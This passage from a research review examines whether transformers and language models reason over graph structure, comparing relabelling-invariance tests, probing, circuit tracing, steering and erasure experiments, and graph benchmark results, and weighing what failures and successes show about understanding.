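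Larger patterns needed more layers. With 300,000 training examples, a fourth layer raised accuracy on squares from 72% to 94%, while accuracy on triangles was already 99% with three layers. Dai and colleagues suggest that a pattern needs about as many layers as it has nodes, but this is only a loose rule, since their four-layer model found 86% of pentagons. Edge lists needed more layers than adjacency lists, perhaps because they are longer. For a complete directed graph of eight nodes, an edge list takes 168 tokens and an adjacency list 120.

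They explain these results by a process they call induced substructure filtration. The model supposedly assembles the pattern from a growing series of node sets,

V₁ ⊆ V₂ ⊆ … ⊆ V_m,

and checks the edges within each set before moving to the next. For a square, it might first find an edge, then a chain of three nodes, then the whole ring.

The main evidence is a series of plots by Dai and colleagues. They took the activation at the last token of each graph and plotted it using t-SNE, which places similar vectors close together on a plane. In layer 2, graphs with the answer 2431 lay near those with the answers 0431 and 2413. By layer 3, the 2431 graphs had moved closer to the 0431 graphs, whose answer shares three nodes in the same order. In the last layer, graphs with different answers formed separate clusters.

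This fits gradual assembly, but any accurate model has to separate graphs with different answers before it outputs those answers. The clusters also follow node numbers, so relabelling the nodes of a graph with its square at 2431 should move it to another cluster. Tracking one graph through many labellings would show whether the model takes equivalent steps each time. Dai and colleagues did not run this test or alter any activations, so their evidence is correlational.

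They also proved that a transformer with m + 2 layers can carry out such a process, but their construction needs on the order of nᵏ dimensions for a pattern of k nodes in a graph of n nodes. For squares in a 16-node graph, nᵏ is 65,536. The trained models have only 384 dimensions, so they must use a method that needs fewer.

One experiment did involve relabelling, but only in the question. Dai and colleagues trained a model on two patterns, a square and a square with a diagonal. The question described the pattern either by name or by a short adjacency list with letters for nodes. They then tested the model with a single letter in place of the description. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

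| Content of the question | Square with diagonal | Square |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the pattern | 91 | 88 |
| Description | 23 | 87 |
| Same description, letters permuted | 74 | 90 |
| Only the letter A | 86 | 13 |
| Only the letter C | 30 | 91 |

Permuting the letters changed accuracy on the diagonal pattern by 50 points, although both versions describe the same pattern and both occurred in training. The letter C alone was enough to make the model look for squares. Because there were only two patterns, the model could learn which letters tend to go with each and ignore the edges in the description. Dai and colleagues also conclude that it relied on key tokens instead of the full structure. The model still had to find the pattern in the graph, so the shortcut affects only half of the task.

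Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned on 1,000 triangle problems to check whether the process also occurs in a general language model. Its activations clustered by answer more clearly in deeper layers, except for a slight decline near the end. This evidence is also correlational, and the model reached only 59% accuracy.

### Token merging and structural memorisation

In a second study, *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing*, Dai, Lo and colleagues (2025) traced which parts of a network contribute to an answer. They trained five-layer transformers on three tasks: finding a path, finding a path when nodes carry attributes, and finding a pattern. They built each data set by sampling small subgraphs from one large background graph, whose nodes kept the same numbers throughout. The models' accuracy ranged from 92% to 99%.

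The tracing method replaces each layer's feed-forward block with a transcoder, a network trained to imitate the block while keeping most of the transcoder's own units at zero. The few active units, called features, are easier to interpret than ordinary activations. The experimenter calculates how much each feature contributes to later features and to the output, and draws the strongest contributions as a diagram.

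The diagrams showed two mechanisms. In one, token merging, the model combines the tokens of an edge into one representation. For example, when the correct path was 4, 5, 7, the model merged the edges 4-5 and 5-7 before it produced 5. In the task with attributes, 222 of 264 such edge merges occurred in layer 3. Merging tended to happen in later layers for denser graphs.

Structural memorisation means that the model has stored edges of the background graph in its weights, so it could predict a node's neighbours from the node's number alone. Early in training on a ten-node background graph, the models learned to give paths valid in that graph before they learned to keep to the edges in the prompt. With 50 nodes, more of the paths were valid in the background graph than in the prompt's subgraph. Each subgraph kept every background edge between its nodes, so some of the paths must have passed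 through nodes that the prompt didn't mention.

A model that relies on memorised edges will make mistakes after relabelling, because if node 331 swaps numbers with another node, its stored neighbours are wrong. Token merging could work under any labels, because it only joins whichever two tokens appear as an edge. A relabelling test could therefore separate the two mechanisms, but Dai and colleagues did not run one. They also do not report changing a feature to see whether the answer changes too. Their diagrams show contributions within a network that contains transcoders, which is more specific evidence than a correlation but weaker than an intervention on the original model. They acknowledge that their small transformers differ from real language models.

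In *GraphGhost*, Dai, Long and colleagues (2025) found the same merging in a five-layer model that solved shortest-path problems with 98% accuracy. Most of the paper studies general language models, including by intervening on them, using questions from mathematics, logic and science. The graphs in that part show how tokens influence one another, so the results provide little evidence about how models handle graphs in a prompt.

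Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) had earlier intervened on a small graph model in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*. Their six-layer transformer had to name the next node on a path to a goal. They changed individual attention weights to find those that affected its answer, then replaced one node number with an unused one to see which weights depended on it. In the algorithm they recovered, each node's token stores the set of nodes reachable from it, and every layer joins these sets. If 3 is reachable from 1 and 5 from 3, the next layer records that 5 is reachable from 1.

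Replacing a node number relabels one node, but the purpose here was to locate dependencies, not to compare the whole algorithm under different labels. The training data also mattered. A model trained on ordinary random graphs often failed when the goal was several steps away, while one trained on graphs designed to make shortcuts useless was almost perfect.

### Combining probes, relabelling and intervention

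An experiment could combine these methods by first training a probe, on prompts with one labelling, to predict from the activations of two nodes whether they share an edge. The experimenter would then test the same probe, without retraining, on graphs with new labels. If the probe fails to recover the edges, the model may represent edges in a way that depends on the names, or the probe may have learned something about the names themselves.

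The last stage is to change the edges in the representation while leaving the prompt alone. For example, the prompt might describe the four-node ring 0-1, 0-3, 1-2, 2-3 and ask which node has no edge to node 0. The answer is 2. The experimenter then edits the activations so that the probe detects the ring 0-2, 0-3, 1-2, 1-3. If the model uses this representation, its answer should change to 1. Under another labelling, the equivalent edit should change the answer to that node's new label. A random edit of the same size should not have this effect.

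Erasing the edges from the activations would be a weaker test. A fall in accuracy would show that the model depends on something in that part of the activations, but not that it reads edges from there. Erasure can also do general damage, so the test would need a control.

### Walks on a grid of words

Studies from 2026 carry out parts of this experiment, using random walks instead of an edge list. The experimenter assigns an unrelated word to each node of a grid, and the prompt lists the words that a walker passes while moving from neighbour to neighbour. Assigning the same words to different nodes relabels the grid.

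Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, studied four open models from the Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 families. They measured how close the activations of neighbouring nodes are by

E = Σ A_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖² / Σ ‖h_i − h_j‖²,

where A is the adjacency matrix and h_i is the average activation for node i's word. Longer walks generally lowered E, meaning that neighbours moved closer together relative to other pairs. This held on average over 50 random word assignments for one of the models on a five-by-five grid, so it did not depend on particular words.

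The models often failed to use this layout. They reliably predicted a valid next word when continuing the walk directly, but not when the walk was in a user's message and they had to reply. The activations reflected the grid about equally well in both cases. In a harder task, the prompt gave examples of a rule such as "two steps down" without stating it, and the model had to apply the rule to a new word. Over 1,000 word assignments, accuracy on a four-by-four grid was about 40%. Some models exceeded 75% when the prompt gave each word's coordinates, so those models could learn the rule. Lepori and colleagues call the layout in the activations largely "inert". They did not intervene on it, so this conclusion rests on the contrast between good representations and poor answers.

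GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which write out their reasoning, did better when the words were arranged in a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both models are now more than a year old, and nobody outside the companies that built them can probe their activations.

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) intervened on Llama-3.1-8B. They used two 16-node graphs, a grid and a ring, and measured whether the model's next-word scores favoured grid neighbours or ring neighbours. In one experiment, copying the last token's activation from a grid prompt into a ring prompt in late layers transferred almost all of the preference for grid neighbours. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the last token's activation in the final layer completely determines the next-word scores.

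Their steering experiment is more informative. They averaged the difference between activations on grid and ring prompts, then added five times this vector to the activations on new ring prompts. This recovered 45% of the difference in preference between the two graphs, while random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. So the model's predictions depend partly on a direction that separates the two kinds of graph. But adding the vector had much less effect on edges missing from the ring prompt, and Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that the model combines inferred structure with copying of word pairs it has seen. Their controls did not move the words to new nodes, so the result doesn't show that the direction is independent of labels.

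The closest study to the full experiment is by Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*. They trained probes on three Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, using five kinds of grid and new assignments of fruit names to nodes. The probe estimates the probability that nodes u and v are neighbours as

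p(u, v) = σ(β − ‖Wᵀh_u − Wᵀh_v‖²),

where W and β are learned and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. For four of the grids, W maps each activation to a point on a plane, and nodes count as neighbours if their points are close.

The probe recovered neighbours on test prompts much better than chance, so it passed the second stage of the experiment, at least for fruit names on a familiar kind of grid. The probe could succeed even if the model hasn't built a map. Neighbouring words appear next to each other in the walk, so their activations may be similar just because they share a context.

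For the intervention, Matsutani and colleagues erased the directions that the probe used:

h_u ← h_u − Π(h_u − h̄).

h̄ is the average over all nodes and Π projects a vector onto those directions, so after the erasure the nodes no longer differ along them. They repeated this 20 times with newly trained probes. As a control, they erased the same number of random directions, matching the size of the change. The task was to find the word two steps to the right, either without demonstrations or after 16 solved examples on the same grid with the words assigned differently.

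With 16 demonstrations, the gap in damage between the two kinds of erasure shifted towards graph erasure in all 15 combinations of model and grid, and significantly in 12. Matsutani and colleagues take this as evidence that demonstrations make the models use the graph representation more. The averages over the 15 combinations, calculated from their results, suggest a different reading. The table gives the fall in the log-probability of the right answer.

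| Erased directions | No demonstrations | 16 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Graph | 0.085 | 0.083 |
| Random | 0.176 | 0.062 |

Erasing the graph directions did about as much damage with 16 demonstrations as with none, whereas random erasure became less harmful. Without demonstrations, random erasure did more damage than graph erasure in 14 of the 15 combinations, which shouldn't happen if graph erasure causes the same general damage plus a specific loss. With 16 demonstrations, graph erasure did more damage in only nine of the 15 combinations. On average, it lowered the probability of the right answer by about 8%, compared with 6% for random erasure. This is weak evidence that the models use the representation.

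The task also allowed a shortcut, because on a four-by-four grid the example pairs and the question use 13 of the 16 words, leaving three candidates for the answer. When Matsutani and colleagues shuffled the final walk, which removes most of the information about the graph, the Qwen3 models stayed nearly as accurate. Stronger models depended more on the walk. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra scored above 80% with 32 demonstrations and did clearly worse when the walk was shuffled. Its activations are not public, so the erasure test can't be repeated on it.

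## What a failed or passed test shows about understanding

To say that a model "understands graph structure" may be to make any of three claims:

- **Invariance:** the model's answers stay the same under relabelling, apart from translation into the new labels.
- **Structural computation:** the model builds a representation of which nodes share an edge and works out its answer from that.
- **No shortcuts:** the model doesn't rely on regularities that happen to predict the right answer.

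A relabelling test directly measures only invariance. If a question has one right answer and the model's answer changes with the labels, the model is not strictly invariant, but it may still compute from the connections. To give the right answer under every labelling, such a model must also read every edge correctly and make no mistakes along the way, and a wrong answer doesn't show which condition failed. Failures refute the claim that a model uses no shortcuts only if they follow a pattern in the labels. Passing doesn't prove the claim, because some shortcuts, such as counting mentions of a node, still work after relabelling.

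### Rival explanations of a failure

| Explanation | Pattern across labellings | Further sign |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut tied to labels | Accuracy is high under one favoured kind of labelling and drops under the others | The drop occurs even on small, easy graphs |
| Errors in reading the graph | Scattered failures, no favoured labelling | The model leaves out or invents edges, and longer names make this worse |
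| Errors in a long computation | Scattered failures, no favoured labelling | The model copies the edges correctly but gets a later step wrong, more often on larger graphs |
| Preferred answer | The answer hardly changes | Nearly all errors go in the same direction |
| Random variation | Scattered failures, no favoured labelling | Identical prompts disagree just as often |

Herbst and colleagues also distinguish systematic from scattered failures. They expect no systematic trend across labellings if the labels contain no clues and the model has no strong bias towards certain positions. G1 does show a trend, because it does worse at bipartite matching with random numberings than with the original one.

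A preferred answer causes a failure only when the experimenter also scores correctness, as when Gemini 2.5 Flash called almost every relabelled copy non-isomorphic.

Random variation is the easiest explanation to rule out. Thomas and Thomas repeated the standard wording of each theorem at temperature 0, found almost no variation, and concluded that all of the inconsistency came from rewording. That excludes noise, but at temperature 0 the prompt also determines whether the model makes a slip in a calculation. Any change to the text can therefore cause or remove a slip, even if the model's method is sound.

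### Errors of computation on larger graphs

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) argues that language models fail at longer versions of simple tasks because they make mistakes in execution, not because they can't reason. If a model gets each step right with probability q and any mistake spoils the answer, its accuracy over n steps is qⁿ. With q = 99.5%, that is 61% for 100 steps and 13% for 400. If mistakes are independent, the model would get exactly one of two relabelled versions of a 100-step problem right 48% of the time, even though it uses a correct method for both.

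The benchmark in *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* measures accuracy on real-world graphs of increasing size. The table gives results for Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, which answered every question eight times. The values are percentages of questions, averaged over nine tasks.

| Nodes | Most common answer right | At least one answer right |
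|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 98 | 100 |
| 16–30 | 85 | 98 |
| 31–50 | 64 | 87 |
| 51–80 | 39 | 72 |
| 81–120 | 27 | 59 |

The model was given the same prompt eight times for each question. On graphs with 81 to 120 nodes, it gave the right answer at least once for 32% of the questions but gave a particular wrong answer more often than the right one. A relabelling test on graphs of this size would therefore find many changed answers even if the labels had no effect.

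The researchers had OpenAI's o3-mini classify the mistakes in Qwen3-32B's written reasoning, and three postgraduate students checked a sample. On tasks that require a search, 35.3% of the errors were in carrying out an algorithm and only 5.5% in choosing one. On tasks suited to greedy algorithms, which build a solution by taking the best next step, the figures were 48.6% and 5.7%. In both groups, more than 21% of the errors came from reproducing the graph incorrectly, for example by adding or dropping an edge.

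Reading errors can be severe even when the graph stays the same size. In another experiment, the researchers used graphs with 80 nodes and 200 edges and lengthened only the node names, which grew the prompts from about 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. DeepSeek R1 had to find the triangle with the greatest total weight, and the share of questions it got right in at least one attempt fell from 100% to 22%. This is a clear failure of invariance, since the names carry no information about the edges. But difficulty finding the edges in a very long text explains the drop better than a shortcut tied to particular names.

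The benchmark paper also compares four ways of writing the graphs and concludes that performance was largely independent of the format. Qwen3-32B's results support this for graphs with 8 to 15 nodes, where it scored 100% in every format on both tasks tested. But the format made a difference when the model had to find minimum spanning trees (the sets of edges that link all nodes with the lowest total weight) in graphs with 31 to 50 nodes. It got 23% of these questions right at least once when an edge list or an adjacency list used street names, and 53% when a table used street names or when numbers replaced the names. The percentages appear to come from only 30 questions each. Still, if the failures come from imperfect execution, the form of the text should matter more as the task gets harder, whereas a shortcut tied to labels should fail on small graphs too.

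### Three ways to pass without understanding

The simplest way to pass is to give a constant answer, such as "no" to every question.

A canonical form supplied from outside has the same effect on the test, because the model receives the same text under every labelling. Thushalika and colleagues suggest computing one before prompting, to guard against inconsistent answers. The invariance then comes entirely from the program that computes the canonical form. For the four-node ring, the canonical edge list is 0-1, 0-2, 1-3, 2-3. A model that "counts triangles" by repeating the last number in the prompt would answer 3 under every original labelling, although the ring has no triangles.

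A model can also hand the problem to a solver, as GRAIN does. When models in the graph-algorithm benchmark could write and run code, Qwen3-32B's majority answers to one question about distances, on graphs with 121 to 160 nodes, rose from 10% to 96.7% correct. GPT-5 mini's majority answers on minimum spanning trees for graphs of that size rose from 0% to 100%. *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes classical graph tasks as nearly solved when models can call graph libraries. Without code, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-72B, an older model, fell from 31.7% on graphs with 10 nodes to 0.5% on graphs with 10,000.

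A model that solves a problem by calling a solver shows some ability, unlike one that gives the same answer every time. In the benchmark's example of a coding prompt, the edges are listed in the text, so the model has to copy them into its program and choose a suitable algorithm. Graphs with 121 to 160 nodes have about 400 edges on average. Models that do this almost without error can read a graph and select a method, which suggests that many of their failures without code happen while they carry out the method. But the solver does the structural computation, so the result doesn't show that the model could do that computation itself.

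### Consistent success and consistent failure

In *Program-of-Thought Reveals LLM Abstraction Ceilings*, Zhou, Bardoliya and colleagues (2026) studied the difference between consistency and correctness. They used 1,121 school maths problems and about six variants of each, with new numbers but the same method of solution. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to solve such problems by writing short programs. They describe the result as "consistency without correctness" and conclude that the models learned to fail in the same way.

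Their main measure is the gap between accuracy on the original problems and "all-variants accuracy", which, despite its name, is the average accuracy over the variants. This gap can stay the same while a model improves. Training Llama on the full problems raised its accuracy from 83.6% to 88.2% on the originals and from 69.2% to 74.6% on the variants, but narrowed the gap only from 14.4 to 13.7 percentage points.

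Zhou and colleagues also counted errors by problem. Their appendix defines a shared error more strictly, as a problem that the model gets wrong in its original form and in every variant. The number of shared errors rose after training, which supports their conclusion. Their main text reports how many problems the model got right in the original form but wrong in at least one variant. Subtracting that number from the total it got right in the original form gives a rough estimate of how many it got right in every form.

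| Share of problems | Llama before | Llama after | Mistral before | Mistral after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right in every version (estimate) | 45% | 69% | 21% | 37% |
| Wrong in every version | 1.8% | 4.3% | 14% | 18% |

On the task used for training, consistent failure increased, but consistent success increased much more, so consistency and correctness mostly rose together. Little of this improvement carried over when Llama had to reason in words instead of writing a program. The number of problems it got right in the original form but wrong in some variant fell only from 611 to 586.

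About 8% of the variants had a wrong reference answer, so even a perfect solver would appear inconsistent on some problems. New numbers can also make the arithmetic harder, which relabelling a graph doesn't do. Relabelling tests still need to count the always-right and always-wrong cases separately, since a single consistency score combines them.

### Edits that should change the answer

*Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot* (2026) reports that, for models that read figures, checks that compare answers across redrawn versions of a figure miss cases where the model gives the same wrong answer every time. Relabelling tests have the same weakness. Adding edits that change the right answer can reveal these errors, but the choice of edit matters.

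In *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms*, Dong and Qin (2026) show this with a graph transformer, not a language model. The model marks which edges of a graph belong to the minimum spanning tree. Attaching a second graph by a single edge can't change the correct marks on the original edges, because no cycle passes through that edge. Attaching it by two edges creates a cycle, and in the examples they selected, exactly one original edge then drops out of the tree.

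Training the network to keep its marks when a second graph was attached by one edge reduced the share of cases in which it wrongly changed a mark from 2.9% to between 0.5% and 2.0%, depending on the method. But when two edges joined the graphs and a mark should have changed, the trained network changed it in only 66–79% of cases, compared with 97.6% for a network without this training. It had partly learned to ignore anything attached to the original graph. Changing an edge weight inside the original graph did not reveal this problem, because the network still responded to about 99.5% of those edits.

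A control for a relabelling test should change the text about as much as relabelling does. One example is the question "How many triangles are there?" about the ring 0-1, 0-3, 1-2, 2-3. Swapping the labels 1 and 2 gives 0-2, 0-3, 1-2, 1-3, which replaces two of the four pairs and leaves the answer at 0. Changing the original list to 0-2, 0-3, 1-3, 2-3 also replaces two pairs, but it creates a triangle of nodes 0, 2 and 3, so the answer becomes 1. A model that answers 0 for all three lists passes the relabelling test but fails the control.

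### Two readings of a changed answer

Thushalika and colleagues call invariance to relabelling "a fundamental requirement for valid structural reasoning". They infer that success on graph problems is not strong evidence of topological understanding. There is a good case for this, because anyone who grasps that node names are arbitrary has no reason to change an answer when the names change, and in their instructed prompt they told the models that the names were arbitrary. The human participants in *InvariantBench* also showed that high consistency is possible.

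Herbst and colleagues suggest instead that a changed answer may reflect only partial competence, since a correctly executed algorithm is invariant to relabelling. They add that answers may vary less as models improve, even before they execute the algorithm perfectly. On this view, a model can have a sound method and still fail many relabelling tests, just as someone who knows long division will sometimes get a different result when they repeat a long calculation.

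The two readings differ partly over whether "understanding" requires reliable performance or only a sound method. They also make different predictions. If imperfect execution is the cause, relabelling should rarely change the answer when the graph is small or a program carries out the steps. Without such predictions, any failure could be blamed on imperfect execution. The results on large graphs fit these predictions well. G1's bipartite matching result fits the other reading better, because accuracy dropped when the nodes no longer had a particular numbering. The isomorphism results fit either reading, since the prompts didn't ask for written steps and the experiment included no identical pairs.

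In *The Illusion of Replacement*, Rezaee (2026) goes further than Thushalika and colleagues. Rezaee reviews 186 papers to assess whether language models can replace networks designed for particular kinds of data, including graphs. The review separates four abilities: describing a structural property, preserving the relevant information, computing with it, and learning to do so efficiently. For graphs, Rezaee credits language models only with the ability to describe structural properties.

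In the isomorphism experiment by Thushalika and colleagues, the models did well on pairs of different graphs and badly on relabelled copies of other graphs. Nobody tested the same pairs before and after relabelling. Rezaee misdescribes this part of the evidence by saying that the experiment found "reliable isomorphism detection under one node labeling" and much worse performance after relabelling the same graph.

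Rezaee also cites Fatemi and colleagues' finding that accuracy differs greatly between ways of writing the same graph, and concludes that the differences must come from what each text preserves of the graph. But every version listed all the edges, so the differences could equally arise when the model reads the text or computes with it.

The review's best argument is that matching outputs don't identify a mechanism. A model may give the same answers as a specialised network because it performs the same computation, because it remembers the answers, or because it has extra information. The same caution applies to failures, since a wrong answer doesn't identify a mechanism either. Rezaee recommends measuring the largest change in a model's output under any relabelling,

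max_π |f(x) − f(π(x))|,

where x is the input and f(x) the output. A constant answer scores zero, and for a yes-or-no question a single slip under one labelling is enough to raise it to its maximum. It is a strict test of invariance, but neither result would settle whether the model computes from the connections.
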